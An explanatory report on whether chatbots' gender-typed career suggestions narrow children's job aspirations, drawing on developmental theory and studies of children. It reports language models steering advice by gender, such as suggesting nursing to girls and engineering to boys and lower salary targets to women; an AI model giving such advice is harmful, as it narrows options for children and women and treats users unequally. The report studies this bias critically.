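# Chatbots, Gender Stereotypes and How Children Come to See Their Future Work

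## The concern and the terms it uses

Chatbots are computer programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, and many children now use them for homework, stories and advice. Some researchers, teachers and children's organisations worry that chatbots pass on old ideas about which jobs are for women and which are for men. They also worry that children who pick up those ideas will rule out work they might have liked.

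Suppose a ten-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she is a girl, that she is good at maths and likes animals and being outdoors, and asks what she could be when she grows up. It suggests vet, nurse, primary school teacher and florist. Her twin brother types the same words with "boy" in place of "girl" and gets vet, engineer, pilot and park ranger. This example is invented, but a real test had similar results. According to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, ChatGPT suggested nursing or childcare to girls and doctor or firefighter to boys when the children's rights organisation Plan International tested it.

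If there is a problem, it is in the difference between the two lists, since each job is fine on its own. Neither twin is likely to notice the difference, because neither has a reason to read the other's answer.

### The claim in five links

Whether the difference matters to the twins' working lives is a further question. The claim that chatbots narrow children's job ideas is really five claims in a row:

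1. Children's ideas about their future jobs are still forming.
2. Messages from outside, such as a story or a remark by a teacher, can move those ideas.
3. Chatbots give gender-typed messages about work.
4. Children meet these messages and believe them.
5. The change lasts.

Each of the five links needs its own evidence. To learn how ideas about jobs form, researchers have to question children of different ages, preferably the same children over several years. To learn whether a message can change those ideas, they need experiments in which some children get the message and others don't. The third link, how a chatbot answers, is the easiest to study because researchers can test it without involving children. To learn whether children believe the answers, they have to involve children again. To show that a change lasts, they have to return to the same children long after the conversation.

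When every step in an argument seems plausible, it is easy to overrate the whole. Suppose each of the five links has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The 80% figure is arbitrary, and real links hold more or less strongly, so a weak one may reduce the harm without eliminating it. But strong evidence about chatbots' answers can't make up for missing evidence about children.

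Even with a complete chain, we would still need to compare the chatbot with whatever advice a child would get without it. A girl who doesn't ask a chatbot about jobs may ask her grandfather, or nobody. If her grandfather suggests a narrower range of jobs than the chatbot does, the chatbot could widen her ideas while still treating her differently from her brother.

### Terms

An occupational aspiration is the job a child says they would like to have. An occupational expectation is the job the child thinks they will have. A girl may want to be a pilot but expect to work in a shop. One can also change without the other. A chatbot that lists only "realistic" jobs might lower the girl's expectation without changing her aspiration, and a researcher who asked only what she would like to be would miss that change.

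Occupational identity is a broader term for a person's sense of what kind of worker they are or will become. A teenager who thinks of herself as someone who fixes things has begun to form an occupational identity before she has settled on a job, and she can keep it even if she loses interest in a particular trade.

A stereotype is a general belief about a group that people apply to its members, such as the belief that women are suited to caring for others. A counter-stereotype is an example that contradicts one, like a male nurse or a female engineer.

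A large language model (LLM) is the text-generating AI system behind a chatbot. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing, from which it learns patterns of wording, including patterns in how people write about women and men. The chatbot is the product a child uses. It includes the model, the company's instructions to it, any filters, and whatever the product stores about the user. Several chatbots can use the same model, so testing the model alone is not enough to establish what a child will read in a particular app.

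Researchers usually look for unequal treatment with a matched-prompt audit. They send a model requests that differ only in a gender cue, such as a name or the word "girl", and compare the answers. The twins' two questions are a matched pair. One pair proves little, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so an audit repeats the comparison many times and looks for a difference larger than this ordinary variation. Because the requests are otherwise identical, a consistent difference must come from the cue.

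Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran two large audits of four leading models, using job candidates who wanted advice on negotiating an offer. The models recommended lower salary targets for women. They also gave higher priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and to pay, mobility and advancement for men. The researchers also had people rate how strongly they associated various employment terms with being the main caregiver or breadwinner, and the differences in advice closely followed those ratings. This is good evidence that current models change career advice according to gender. However, the candidates were adults with an offer to negotiate, and the audits did not measure what anyone did with the advice.

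### Who does which jobs now

A gender-typed occupation is one that mostly women or mostly men do, or that people widely see as belonging to one sex. Many jobs in the United States still fit the first part of that definition. The percentages below are for 2025 and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The men's column is 100 percent minus the women's share.

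| Occupation | Women (%) | Men (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 97.1 | 2.9 |
| Childcare workers | 93.2 | 6.8 |
| Registered nurses | 87.3 | 12.7 |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 79.2 | 20.8 |
| Physicians (excluding surgeons, radiologists and emergency doctors) | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Software developers | 20.3 | 79.7 |
| Mechanical engineers | 11.2 | 88.8 |
| Firefighters | 5.1 | 94.9 |

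Teaching young children has the largest gender imbalance of any job in the table, although much of the public discussion is about girls and engineering. Men hold less than 3% of these teaching posts. A boy who likes looking after small children has about as few male role models as a girl who wants to be a firefighter has female ones.

The separation of men and women into different jobs is not fading quickly. In the European Union, women made up 40.8% of scientists and engineers in 2025, only half a percentage point more than ten years before, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Gender gap persists among scientists and engineers despite sector growth* (2026). *Revisiting occupational segregation and the valuation of women's work* (2026), a study of American survey data from 1972 to 2024, finds that segregation remains pronounced, with only small rises in men's share of many care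 jobs. It also finds that between 2015 and 2024, each additional percentage point in an occupation's share of women was associated with wages about 0.2% lower for both men and women, after controlling for other observable differences. This is a correlation, but it means that children who rule out jobs because of gender may also be ruling out higher pay.

How many occupations count as gender-typed depends on the cut-off. American elementary and middle school teaching counts as female-typed if the threshold is 75% women, but falls just short if it is 80%. A recent brief from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, classed 19% of 436 occupations worldwide as female-dominated, 20% as male-dominated and 61% as mixed, People Matters reported. By that count, a chatbot with an accurate picture of the world's occupations would have plenty of jobs to put on both twins'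 lists.

The other half of the definition is what people see as a man's or a woman's job, and this can change more slowly than who does the job. "Doctor" is a standard example of a male job in writing on AI bias, but women make up over 40% of the physicians in the table. Among American surgeons, they make up only about a quarter.

### Describing the workforce and steering a child

If a child asks whether most nurses are women, the right answer is yes. A chatbot that denied this or dodged the question to avoid sounding sexist would misinform the child. So a model is not biased simply because it reports real gender differences in the workforce.

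The case is different when a child asks what she could be and the answer depends on her sex. A nurse is probably a woman, but advice starts with the person and suggests a job, and the same statistics give very little support for that. The Bureau's totals imply that about 13% of American women in professional occupations are registered nurses, compared with nearly 3% of the men. That difference is large, but about 87% of professional women do something other than nursing, so being a girl is a poor reason to suggest it, particularly to a child who has just listed her interests.

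The girl asked for possibilities, and a forecast of what girls usually end up doing doesn't supply them. A recommendation system does have to guess from the data it has, and using gender may make its guesses right slightly more often. But that data comes from a workforce that earlier expectations helped to shape. *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report on the labour market by Seo and Chung, describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which AI absorbs gender bias from existing data and can then amplify it. Career advice is an obvious place for such a cycle because, if children follow the suggestions, their choices become part of later statistics.

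Description and steering need different checks. A description can be checked against employment figures, and a correct one stays the same whoever asks. Steering can be detected only by comparing the list of careers a model suggests to a girl with the list it suggests to a boy. A model can give the right percentage of female engineers and still leave engineering off the girl's list.

A model can also describe the workforce inaccurately by exaggerating a real imbalance between women and men. If nine in ten of the doctors in a chatbot's stories were men, the stories would greatly overstate the share of American doctors who are men. The problem is older than chatbots. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), a paper on AI-generated pictures of people at work, cites earlier research which found that Google's image results exaggerated job stereotypes and under-represented women. That research also found that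 changing the mix of women and men in the results could shift people's views of the real proportions. Whether beliefs about who does a job affect whether a child wants to do it is a separate question.

### Who has raised the concern, and on what grounds

*Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on science education and gender stereotypes, was early to raise concerns about children in particular. It argues that repeated stereotyped language may reinforce the assumptions behind it, and that children adopt such assumptions young, citing a study in which third-grade girls rated themselves worse at mathematics than boys did, although their test scores were no different. *Apertus* (2025), the developers' technical report on an open language model of the same name, also lists gender stereotypes in career advice among the harms to guard against. In one of its test prompts, a girl who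 loves art and design asks what job to pursue.

*LLMs and Childhood Safety* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a review of the dangers that language models may pose to children, states the concern most fully. Stereotyped ideas about work are one of many risks it covers, along with privacy, self-harm and emotional dependence. The review argues that language models tend to link "doctor" with men and "nurse" with women, and favour men for prestigious occupations. It says that children lack the critical habits to question a fluent answer, that many assume the machine must be right, and that parents can't easily see or correct what the chatbot tells them. It concludes that the stereotypes may therefore shape children's career aspirations, and that for those aged 12 to 17, ideas about who should be a doctor, engineer or scientist "can leave a lasting impact".

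Several of these steps are reasonable, but the review doesn't measure the harm it describes, and its researchers tested no children. They searched Google Scholar with phrases such as "chatgpt + risks + kids", collected 108 references and treated 57 as the most pertinent. They cite Deshpande and colleagues' *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) for the link between doctors and men, but that paper studies the offensive text ChatGPT produces when a user assigns it a persona. They cite Nayeem and Rafiei's *KidLM* (2024), a paper on building language models for children, for the effect of stereotypes on older children's self-esteem. They list eight works under the heading of bias and stereotyping, on subjects including child mental health care and second-language learning, and none of the titles mentions careers or aspirations.

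Jiao and colleagues infer the harm to children's aspirations from bias in the models. They offer evidence that chatbots give gender-typed messages and some evidence that children trust them, but they assume that the messages change a child's plans and that the change lasts. Their emphasis on teenagers is also open to question, because in the American researcher Linda Gottfredson's theory, children begin to rule out jobs as wrong for their sex well before the age of 12.

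The concern has also reached classrooms. In *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?*, an article for science teachers, Wössner (2026) cites research in which children as young as two and a half distinguished stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones, and notes that models are trained on biased human writing. Wössner asks teachers to make sure that pupils learn about these biases when they use chatbots. The article acknowledges that developers have reduced the open stereotyping researchers found in 2023, but warns that the remaining bias is harder to spot. For example, a model screening job applicants may now favor the woman but still suggest a lower salary for her.

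## How children rule occupations in and out, and how long it lasts

Whether a chatbot can narrow a child's ideas about work depends first on when those ideas form and how fixed they become. In 1952, the American economist Eli Ginzberg divided career choice into fantasy choices before the age of 11, tentative choices from 11 to 17, and realistic choices after that. The psychologist Donald Super treated it as a lifelong effort to find work that fits one's changing idea of oneself. Linda Gottfredson gave gender a much larger role, and much of the later research on girls' and boys' job choices starts from her theory.

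*Circumscription and compromise* (Gottfredson, 1981) describes two processes. In circumscription, children rule out, step by step, the jobs they see as unsuitable for someone like them. In compromise, which comes later, people give up jobs they would prefer for ones that are easier to get. On this account, children reach a choice mostly by ruling jobs out, and they start in the first years of primary school.

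### A shared map of jobs

Gottfredson's theory starts from the idea that adults share much the same mental map of occupations, whatever their sex or social class. The map arranges jobs from left to right by sextype, which is how far people see a job as a man's or a woman's, and from bottom to top by prestige. Wee's doctoral thesis, *Compromises in Career-Related Decisions* (2010), which tests part of the theory, puts engineers and butchers at the far left, nurses at the far right, doctors and lawyers near the top, and sales clerks and plumbers lower down.

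The map also shows the field of work, usually as one of six types that the psychologist John Holland defined. Realistic work is hands-on, Investigative work is analytical, and Artistic work is creative. Social work, in Holland's sense, means any job helping or teaching people. Enterprising jobs involve persuading and competing, and Conventional jobs involve clerical or detailed tasks.

In *Class Exercise*, a lesson plan on the theory, small groups of students rate a list of occupations and plot them on an empty chart. The teacher can expect the groups' charts to look nearly alike. According to the plan, children begin to take sextype and prestige seriously in primary school, and by 13 they have the same mental map of occupations as adults.

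The more contested part of the theory is that children use the map to cross out whole regions of it.

### Four stages of elimination

In *Circumscription and Compromise*, a later encyclopedia entry, Gottfredson sets out the stages by age. From 3 to 5, children sort people into the big and powerful and the small and weak. They learn that adults have jobs and stop saying they will be an animal or a fantasy character when they grow up, but they don't yet rule out any real job.

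From ages 6 to 8, children judge people and jobs by what they can see. The most obvious difference to them is sex, which they understand through clothes and behaviour. Gottfredson's (2012) lecture slides, *Circumscription and Compromise Theory of Career Development*, describe children of this age as either-or thinkers who see a job as being for boys or for girls and begin to rule out those they see as being for the other sex.

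Between 9 and 13, children become acutely aware of social standing and can now think about two dimensions at once. They rule out jobs that people in their social circle would look down on, and jobs whose training seems too hard. The lowest status they will accept rises with their parents' own status. This lower limit also matters more for men's choices than for women's, according to *The Interest Profiles and Interest Congruence of Male and Female Students*, because typically male jobs vary more in prestige than typically female ones.

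At about 14, young people begin to look closely at their own interests, values and abilities, and to reject fields of work that don't fit. By then, a girl has already spent about eight years ruling out jobs on other grounds.

The occupations that remain after the first ones are ruled out form the zone of acceptable alternatives, the range of jobs where a young person could imagine belonging. Its limits are the most masculine or feminine job the person will tolerate, the lowest prestige they will accept, and the greatest effort they will make. The zone often leaves out jobs that would suit the person's interests and abilities.

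In her original paper, Gottfredson calls this narrowing "progressive and usually permanent", and in her slides she describes occupational choice as mostly complete before adolescence. According to *Class Exercise*, young people reconsider a rejected job only if something forces or encourages them to. Gottfredson lists reopening discarded options among the things career guidance can do, and in principle a chatbot could do it too.

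Gottfredson's stages describe when children rule out jobs, but not why girls' and boys' tastes differ. She attributes part of that difference to genes, an explanation that experiments on children's preferences test more directly.

### The theory applied to one child

Ida is our name for the girl who told a chatbot that she liked maths, animals and being outdoors. We assume that her parents both went to university and work in offices. The table places ten jobs roughly where most adults might, then shows what the theory predicts over the course of her childhood.

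| Job | Sextype | Prestige | Field | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineer | Masculine | High | Investigative | Ida drops it at 7 as a boys' job |
| Car mechanic | Masculine | Low | Realistic | Ida drops it at 7 as a boys' job |
| Hairdresser | Feminine | Low | Artistic | Ida drops it at 10 as too low |
| Shop assistant | Neutral | Low | Enterprising | Ida drops it at 10 as too low |
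| Surgeon | Slightly masculine | Very high | Investigative | Ida drops it at 12 as too hard |
| Primary school teacher | Feminine | Middle | Social | Ida drops it at 15 as the wrong field |
| Nurse | Feminine | Middle | Social | Ida drops it at 15 as the wrong field |
| Accountant | Neutral | Fairly high | Conventional | Ida drops it at 15 as the wrong field |
| Vet | Neutral | High | Investigative | Ida keeps it |
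| Ecologist | Neutral | Fairly high | Investigative | Ida first hears of it at 15 and adds it |

At 4 Ida wants to be a horse, and at 5 she gives that up. Her later decisions needn't be well informed. She rules out surgery as too hard but keeps veterinary medicine, although both take years of difficult training. She adds ecologist late because teenagers are still learning what jobs exist, so a zone of acceptable jobs can gain new ones while its boundaries stay the same.

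At 7, Ida's twin brother rules out becoming a hairdresser, teacher or nurse, but still considers becoming an engineer or mechanic. By the time the twins ask the chatbot their question at 10, both have been ruling out jobs for several years. If the theory is right, Ida ruled out engineering herself three years earlier, and a list without it leaves that decision in place rather than causing it. Her brother's list does the same for nursing.

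Suppose Ida fails to get a place to train as a vet. Gottfredson predicts that she will first give up the field and look for a job of similar prestige that she doesn't mind being seen to do, such as accountancy or teaching. If she can't get one, she will accept lower prestige and work in a shop or a salon. She will take a job of the wrong sextype only as a last resort, because Gottfredson thinks gender is closer to the centre of a person's self-image than prestige or interests are. So Ida would take the shop job before an engineering job, although engineering pays better and would use her maths.

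In 1996 Gottfredson revised this part of the theory so that what people put first depends on how bad their options are. According to Wee's summary, people go by interest when choosing among jobs they like, by prestige when the jobs are merely acceptable, and by sextype only when they would rather refuse every option.

### Whether the range of jobs narrows

Children seem to learn the sextypes earlier than the theory's timetable suggests. *Logics of career choice*, a paper on a career guidance workshop, cites research in which 3-year-olds could already sort the jobs they were shown into male and female ones. This agrees with the research on toddlers that Wössner mentions. The theory could still be right, since a child can know for years that firefighters are usually men before deciding that she can't be one. But these findings mean that children can take in messages about who does which job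 well before the age of 6.

The evidence fits less well with the claim that the range keeps shrinking. Leung (1988), in *An Examination of Circumscription and Compromise in Career Decision-Making Among College Students*, gave 151 women and 95 men a list of 155 occupations and asked which ones they had considered at different periods of their lives. Leung then calculated the range of sextype and prestige each student had considered in each period. Both ranges tended to widen until about 16 or 17. The men had considered more prestigious jobs than the women, but were less likely to have considered jobs associated with the other sex.

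A defender of the theory could reply that the students were recalling their childhoods, and people probably remember what they wanted at 17 better than what they wanted at 7. The students had also all reached university, so they may have kept more options open than other young people did. And a list of jobs considered doesn't show which jobs a child had ruled out, since a 7-year-old who knows of only a dozen jobs can't consider many, however open-minded she is. Even so, the theory implies that the sextype boundary is set early and then stays fixed, which is hard to reconcile with a range of sextypes that keeps growing for ten years.

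Studies that question children at the time don't rely on later memories. Few of them cover primary school children, and the most useful one for this question is small.

### Seventy-eight children in North East England

Davenport and Padwick (2025), in *Making their minds up*, followed 43 girls and 35 boys at three primary schools in areas of deprivation. The children were aged 7 to 9 in 2019 and 10 or 11 in 2021. Each time, they listed on a worksheet up to three jobs they would like and their reasons. The schools belonged to an outreach project that promoted careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The pandemic disrupted the project, so Davenport and Padwick treat the answers as a record of what children wanted, not as a test of whether the activities worked.

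Nearly all the children could name a job, and the jobs they named were strongly gendered. Boys most often named footballer in both 2019 (37%) and 2021 (31%), followed by police officer. Girls most often named teacher in 2019 (28%) and actor in 2021 (23%).

It is not entirely clear how much the children changed their minds, because Davenport and Padwick describe the main result in two ways. They report in the abstract that 60% of the children changed their aspirations completely, but in the results section that 60% changed at least one. The first version fits the other numbers better. Thirty-eight percent kept at least one aspiration or moved to a closely related one, which brings the total to nearly 100%. If the 60% included children who dropped one job and kept another, the two groups would overlap and the total should be well over 100%. So probably about three in five children had dropped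 every job they had wanted two years earlier.

Children report more stability than this when they look back. Davenport and Padwick cite an earlier English survey in which 65% of pupils aged 11 and 12 said they had known what job they wanted for at least two years, though some of them may have forgotten what they used to want.

The children's choices did not narrow either. As a group they named 71 different jobs in 2019 and 92 in 2021. Of the 25 children who named the same number of jobs (two or three) both times, nine chose jobs from more kinds of work than before, ten from the same number and six from fewer. These results concern kinds of work, not sextype, but they agree with Leung's view that children's range grows as they learn what jobs exist.

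The study's most worrying figures are for STEM jobs. In 2019, 22 of the 43 girls (51%) named a STEM job, compared with 9 of the 35 boys (26%). Two years later, 14 girls (33%) and 14 boys (40%) did. Davenport and Padwick call this clear evidence that children are learning and internalising what is socially acceptable for their gender.

The small sample is one reason to be more cautious. Fourteen girls lost a STEM aspiration and six gained one. If each girl who switched had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The contrast between girls and boys is harder to attribute to chance (a similar calculation gives about 3%), but it is still based on 31 children from three schools.

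The other reason is the kind of job the girls gave up. Of the 22 who named a STEM job in 2019, 11 wanted to be vets, 9 wanted to be doctors, nurses or dentists, and the other two wanted to be an astronaut and a scientist. Girls who stop wanting to be vets or nurses are unlikely to have stopped because they see those as boys' jobs. By Gottfredson's timetable, these children had just reached the age when they start to worry about difficulty and status, so some of the girls may have decided that the training was too hard. Others may have found something they liked better, such as acting.

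The children's reasons also suggest who influences them. They wrote about hobbies, helping people and animals, and relatives. One wanted to be a nail technician because "I love watching my Mum". Only two mentioned a role model from outside the family, one of whom named the footballer Sergio Agüero. A child can't list every influence on a worksheet, and screens must explain some of the popularity of football and YouTube. Still, a chatbot's suggestions have to compete with what a child sees a parent do every day.

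### How the pattern lasts when the choices don't

Most children changed their minds, yet the difference between girls and boys stayed, because children can change their aspirations many times within the range of jobs they find acceptable. A girl who goes from teacher to hairdresser to nurse has changed her aspiration twice but not its sextype. If every girl in a class did something similar, a researcher who tracked individuals would find constant change, even though a yearly count of the class's answers by sextype would stay the same.

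Creative jobs such as singer, artist and author show how strong this effect can be. In 2019, 18 of the 43 girls and 6 of the 35 boys in the English study named one, a gap of 25 percentage points. By 2021, 23 girls and 10 boys did, and the gap was still 25 points. If the children who changed their minds had chosen their new jobs without regard to sex, only the 38% who kept an aspiration would have preserved the old gap, which would have shrunk to about 10 points (0.38 × 25). It didn't shrink, so the new choices must have been about as gendered as the old ones.

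By contrast, 11 of the 13 boys who wanted to be footballers in 2019 still wanted to be in 2021. Three girls named football each year, but they were not the same girls. The pattern among boys lasted because individual boys stuck to their choice. Davenport and Padwick can't say why, though a boy who wants to play football probably has more friends who want the same thing than a girl does.

A change of dream job is a poor measure of harm from chatbots, because many children will name a different job two years later whatever they read in the meantime. A study therefore needs a comparison group. It also needs to ask children which other jobs they can imagine doing and which they have ruled out, because a chatbot could narrow the range of jobs a boy would consider without changing his wish to be a footballer.

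### Tests of the order of compromise

The prediction that people hold on to sextype longest has been tested more than the childhood stages, nearly always with students making imaginary choices. Wee describes a 2003 study by Blanchard and Lichtenberg in which participants rated 89 occupations for sextype, prestige and how well they matched their own interests. Two weeks later they sorted the same occupations into acceptable, uncertain and unacceptable. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of their three piles and had them rank eight jobs from it. People ranking acceptable jobs went mainly by interest. For people ranking uncertain or unacceptable jobs, sextype and prestige mattered more. This supports the prediction that people give up their interests first, but doesn't clearly show whether they give up prestige before sextype.

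In that experiment, each person faced only one level of compromise, and the analysis used only their top choice. Wee's own experiment put each of 194 final-year students at the University of Illinois through all three levels and used all their choices. The students chose by interest among jobs they preferred, as the theory predicts. When they had to choose among jobs they had called unacceptable, the women tended to take the more feminine one, also as predicted. But the men leaned towards the more feminine job too, though much less than the women did, while the theory predicts that they would favour the more masculine one.

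The men's result may not hold for men in general. Only 44 men took part, and Wee recruited partly through the psychology department's advising office, where the men were probably comfortable with a field that attracts many women. A job may also be too masculine for a male student as well as for a female one, if dirt or danger puts him off. Gottfredson's scheme doesn't obviously account for that.

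A much larger study went against the theory. *Stability of career aspirations* (Junk, 2008) compared the career choices of 2,353 women at a group of American colleges and 321 men at Harvard and Vassar with the choices the same people gave a year later. If people protect sextype most, it should be the feature of their choice that changes least, but prestige and the degree to which the job involved working with things or with people were both more stable.

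Jobs that people see as feminine tend to involve people, and jobs they see as masculine tend to involve things. Junk used statistical controls to separate these features. But holding the people-or-things side of a job constant may also remove much of what makes the job seem masculine or feminine, leaving a sextype measure that has little to do with how anyone chooses.

The other reply, from Wee, is that the revised theory predicts people will put sextype first only when a compromise is severe, and students at Harvard and Vassar rarely have to choose between jobs they find unacceptable. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test. The decisive test would be a study of school leavers in places with few jobs, and experiments with students can't replace it.

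Wee concludes from the research as a whole that sextype, prestige and type of work all affect people's choices, but that the evidence on their ranking is "inconsistent and inconclusive". The worry about chatbots does not depend much on the exact ranking. If sextype influences choices at all, a message that makes a job look more masculine or feminine could change who is willing to consider it.

People also differ in how rigid their boundaries are. Wee cites a 1990 study by Leung and Harmon in which women crossed gender boundaries more often than men. People who described themselves as having both masculine and feminine traits had the most flexible zones. Together with Leung's earlier result, this suggests that boys may often have narrower zones than girls.

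### What 15-year-olds expect

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks 15-year-olds what job they expect to have at about 30. The question, part of the OECD's international PISA school tests, measures expectations, whereas the English worksheets measured aspirations. According to the OECD's *The State of Global Teenage Career Preparation*, which uses PISA results from 2000 to 2022 in more than 80 countries, teenagers' job expectations have changed little since 2000, although the labour market has changed a lot.

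Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, reports in *Young people's career expectations aren't meeting labour-market realities* that the share of teenagers who cannot name a future job has risen from barely one in four in 2000 to 39%. He calls this a crisis. The rise also fits poorly with the idea that occupational choice is mostly complete before adolescence, although a teenager who can't name a job may still be sure about the ones she would never do. Teenagers without a plan presumably also have the most reason to ask a chatbot for ideas.

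The size of the gender difference depends on how broadly jobs are grouped. The OECD's *What kind of careers in science do 15-year-old boys and girls expect* puts the share of 15-year-olds in OECD countries who expected to work in a science-related occupation at almost one in four in the 2015 tests, with nearly the same share for girls and boys. But that group included doctors and nurses along with engineers and computing professionals, and an even balance across such a broad group can conceal large differences between jobs. Among the English primary school children, for example, the girls' STEM jobs were mostly medical or to do with animals, while the boys' were mostly in engineering, technology and the physical sciences.

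The difference between boys and girls is clearer in narrower job categories. Among students with high scores in the 2018 tests, which *Dream Jobs Teenagers Career Aspirations and the Future of Work* analyses, boys were far more likely than girls to expect a job in science and engineering. Since these students all did well, a lack of ability can't be the main explanation.

STEM fields could lose many of the students who are best at science. In the newest results, from 2025, about 1.9 million students across 91 countries and economies reached the top levels in science, but only 55% of them expected to work in a STEM-related job, according to the OECD's *Multidimensional student learning in PISA 2025*. That percentage combines girls and boys.

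### From teenage plans to adult jobs

A stable aspiration can still be a poor predictor of the job a child will end up doing. In the English study, the boys who wanted to be footballers stuck to that choice more firmly than almost anyone else, but hardly any of them will play professionally.

The OECD's figures imply a limit on how well teenagers' expectations can predict their jobs. Schleicher reports that 58% of the 15-year-olds who name a job expect a professional occupation, and the OECD finds that this doesn't match the jobs that exist. If 30% of jobs were professional, for example, at least 28 of every 58 teenagers who expect such a job, or nearly half, would have to do other work, even if no one else took any of the professional jobs.

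Cochran, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Adolescent Occupational Aspirations*, connected teenagers' aspirations with their careers in midlife. They expected family background, ability and gender to shape the aspirations and influence later achievement, and they found that a model built on Gottfredson's theory fitted the data well. A good fit means that the relationships in the data resemble those the theory implies, not that teenagers ended up in the jobs they had named. Career success also measures how far people advanced, so a girl who wanted to be an engineer and became a senior accountant could count as a success.

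Career aspirations change faster in adolescence than in adulthood and become remarkably stable by about 30, according to *Everything You Need To Know About Career Development* (1992), a review that draws on Gottfredson's early work with Becker. A child who talks to a chatbot at 10 has twenty years before reaching that age, during which school, friends, bosses and luck could undo the conversation's effect or add to it. One conversation is therefore unlikely to have a lasting effect, but this reasoning applies less to a child who gets the same kind of answer every week for years.

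Falling short of an early aspiration may itself harm mental health. Wee describes a study by Carr of a large sample of women whose occupations were recorded 17 years after they had stated their aspirations. Women who had fallen short reported worse psychological health and more symptoms of depression than women who had met or exceeded their aspirations. Poor health can also hold back a career, so each may affect the other. Still, it would be wrong to assume that higher aspirations are always better for children, whatever their chances of achieving them.

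Aspirations also seem to follow expectations. In a study that Wee describes, Armstrong and Crombie asked 502 Canadian teenagers in grades 8, 9 and 10 which job they wanted and which they thought they would get. Where the two differed, the teenagers' aspirations later moved towards their earlier expectations. So a girl who wants to be a pilot but expects to work in a shop is more likely than other would-be pilots to stop wanting to be one. If a chatbot lowered only her expectation, her aspiration might follow a year or two later, when nobody would connect the change with the chatbot.

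## Why girls and boys come to want different jobs

A seven-year-old girl may rule out engineering as a boys' job without ever having met an engineer. Psychologists explain this in several ways. Gender schema theory focuses on how children sort activities by sex, expectancy-value theory on what they expect to gain by trying something, and social learning theory on the people they watch. According to biological accounts, girls' and boys' interests differ somewhat from the start. These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about what a chatbot could change.

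### Sorting activities by gender

A schema is a network of associations that helps a person take in new information quickly. The American psychologist Sandra Bem proposed in 1981 that children build one for gender. For example, a girl notices that her mother always washes the dishes and associates dishwashing with women. Because she knows she is a girl, she concludes that dishwashing is for her. She then takes in information that fits her own sex more easily than information that doesn't, which reinforces the schema.

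Children who know the same stereotypes can still react differently. A later version of the theory, summarised in *Preschool Gender-Typed Play Behavior Predicts Adolescent Gender-Typed Occupational Interests* (Kung, 2021), adds that a child first judges whether gender matters to an activity at all, and only then decides whether to join in. Children's interests can also shape their stereotypes. A girl who finds coding dull may conclude that girls in general do, so a link between girls' stereotypes and their interests doesn't show which came first.

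*Gender stereotypes about interests start early and cause gender disparities* (Master, Meltzoff and Cheryan, 2021) reports two surveys and two experiments. In the larger survey, of 1,544 American pupils in grades 1 to 12, 63% thought that girls were less interested than boys in engineering, and only 9% thought the opposite. For computer science the figures were 51% and 14%. Children held the engineering stereotype by first grade, at about six. The more strongly a girl believed it, the less interested she tended to be in engineering (a correlation of −0.32), but this belief accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in girls' interest.

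In the first experiment, 50 eight-year-old girls heard about two activities in closed folders, the "triangle activity" and the "rectangle activity". The researcher told each girl that girls were much less interested than boys in one of them, picked at random, and that girls and boys were equally interested in the other. She also said that girls and boys did equally well at both. The girls were much less interested in the stereotyped activity than in the other one, by 1.10 standard deviations (d = 1.10). Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Only 10 of the 50 girls chose to take the stereotyped activity home.

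The second experiment included boys as well as girls and tested 122 children aged eight and nine with computer science activities. The stereotype again lowered girls' interest (d = 0.69), and 35% of them took the stereotyped activity home. Boys were equally interested in both activities. When the researcher said that girls and boys liked an activity equally, girls' and boys' interest in it did not differ significantly. Girls also expected to belong less in the stereotyped activity, and this statistically accounted for much of their lower interest.

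This is strong evidence that a sentence about what girls like can change what a girl wants to do next, but weaker evidence about careers. The girls couldn't look inside the folders, so they had little other information about them, and the researcher repeated the stereotype when asking which one they wanted. A girl who has spent a year in a coding club knows far more about coding than one sentence can tell her. The researchers measured only short-term effects and call for work on how long they last.

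### Expected success and value

In expectancy-value theory, which the American psychologist Jacquelynne Eccles and her colleagues developed for school and career choices, people choose a task according to how well they expect to do and how much they value it. They value it more if they enjoy it, find it useful and think it fits who they are, and less if it takes a lot of effort or means giving up other options. Older versions of the theory multiply expectation by value. Suppose a girl thinks she has a 90% chance of doing well in coding, which she values at 2 out of 10, and a 60% chance in drama, which she values at 6. Coding scores 1.8 and drama 3.6, so she picks drama. Even if she were certain of doing well in coding, its score would rise only to 2, and she would still pick drama.

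A stereotype about who is clever could affect children's expectations. Bian, Leslie and Cimpian (2017), in *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability emerge early and influence children's interests*, told American children about someone "really, really smart" without revealing the person's sex, and asked them to pick that person from pictures of unfamiliar women and men. Five-year-old girls and boys mostly chose their own sex, about equally often. Six- and seven-year-old girls were less likely than boys to do so, but still chose a woman about half the time. They had lost the preference for their own sex, but their choices don't show a belief that only men are brilliant.

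The researchers then described two new games to 64 children aged six and seven, one for children who are really, really smart and one for children who try really, really hard. Girls were less interested than boys in the first game, but not in the second. Among 96 other children, the difference appeared at six but not at five. The older girls knew that girls get good marks at school, but this didn't make them more likely to think of girls as brilliant.

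Researchers elsewhere have found the same stereotype, though not always at the same age. *Gender stereotypes about intellectual ability in Japanese children*, which covers ages four to seven, reports signs of it only at about seven, and the results depended partly on the pictures used. In *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype*, Zhao, Setoh and colleagues (2022) tested 731 adults and 8- to 12-year-olds in Singapore with a task that measures how readily people associate men or women with genius. The association was stronger in older children and in children whose parents also had it.

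Girls' beliefs about what girls enjoy may matter more than their beliefs about what girls are good at. When Master and colleagues used the two beliefs to predict girls' interest in computer science, the belief about enjoyment was the better predictor in both surveys. If enjoyment does matter more, a chatbot that assures a girl she is clever enough to code is addressing the less important belief.

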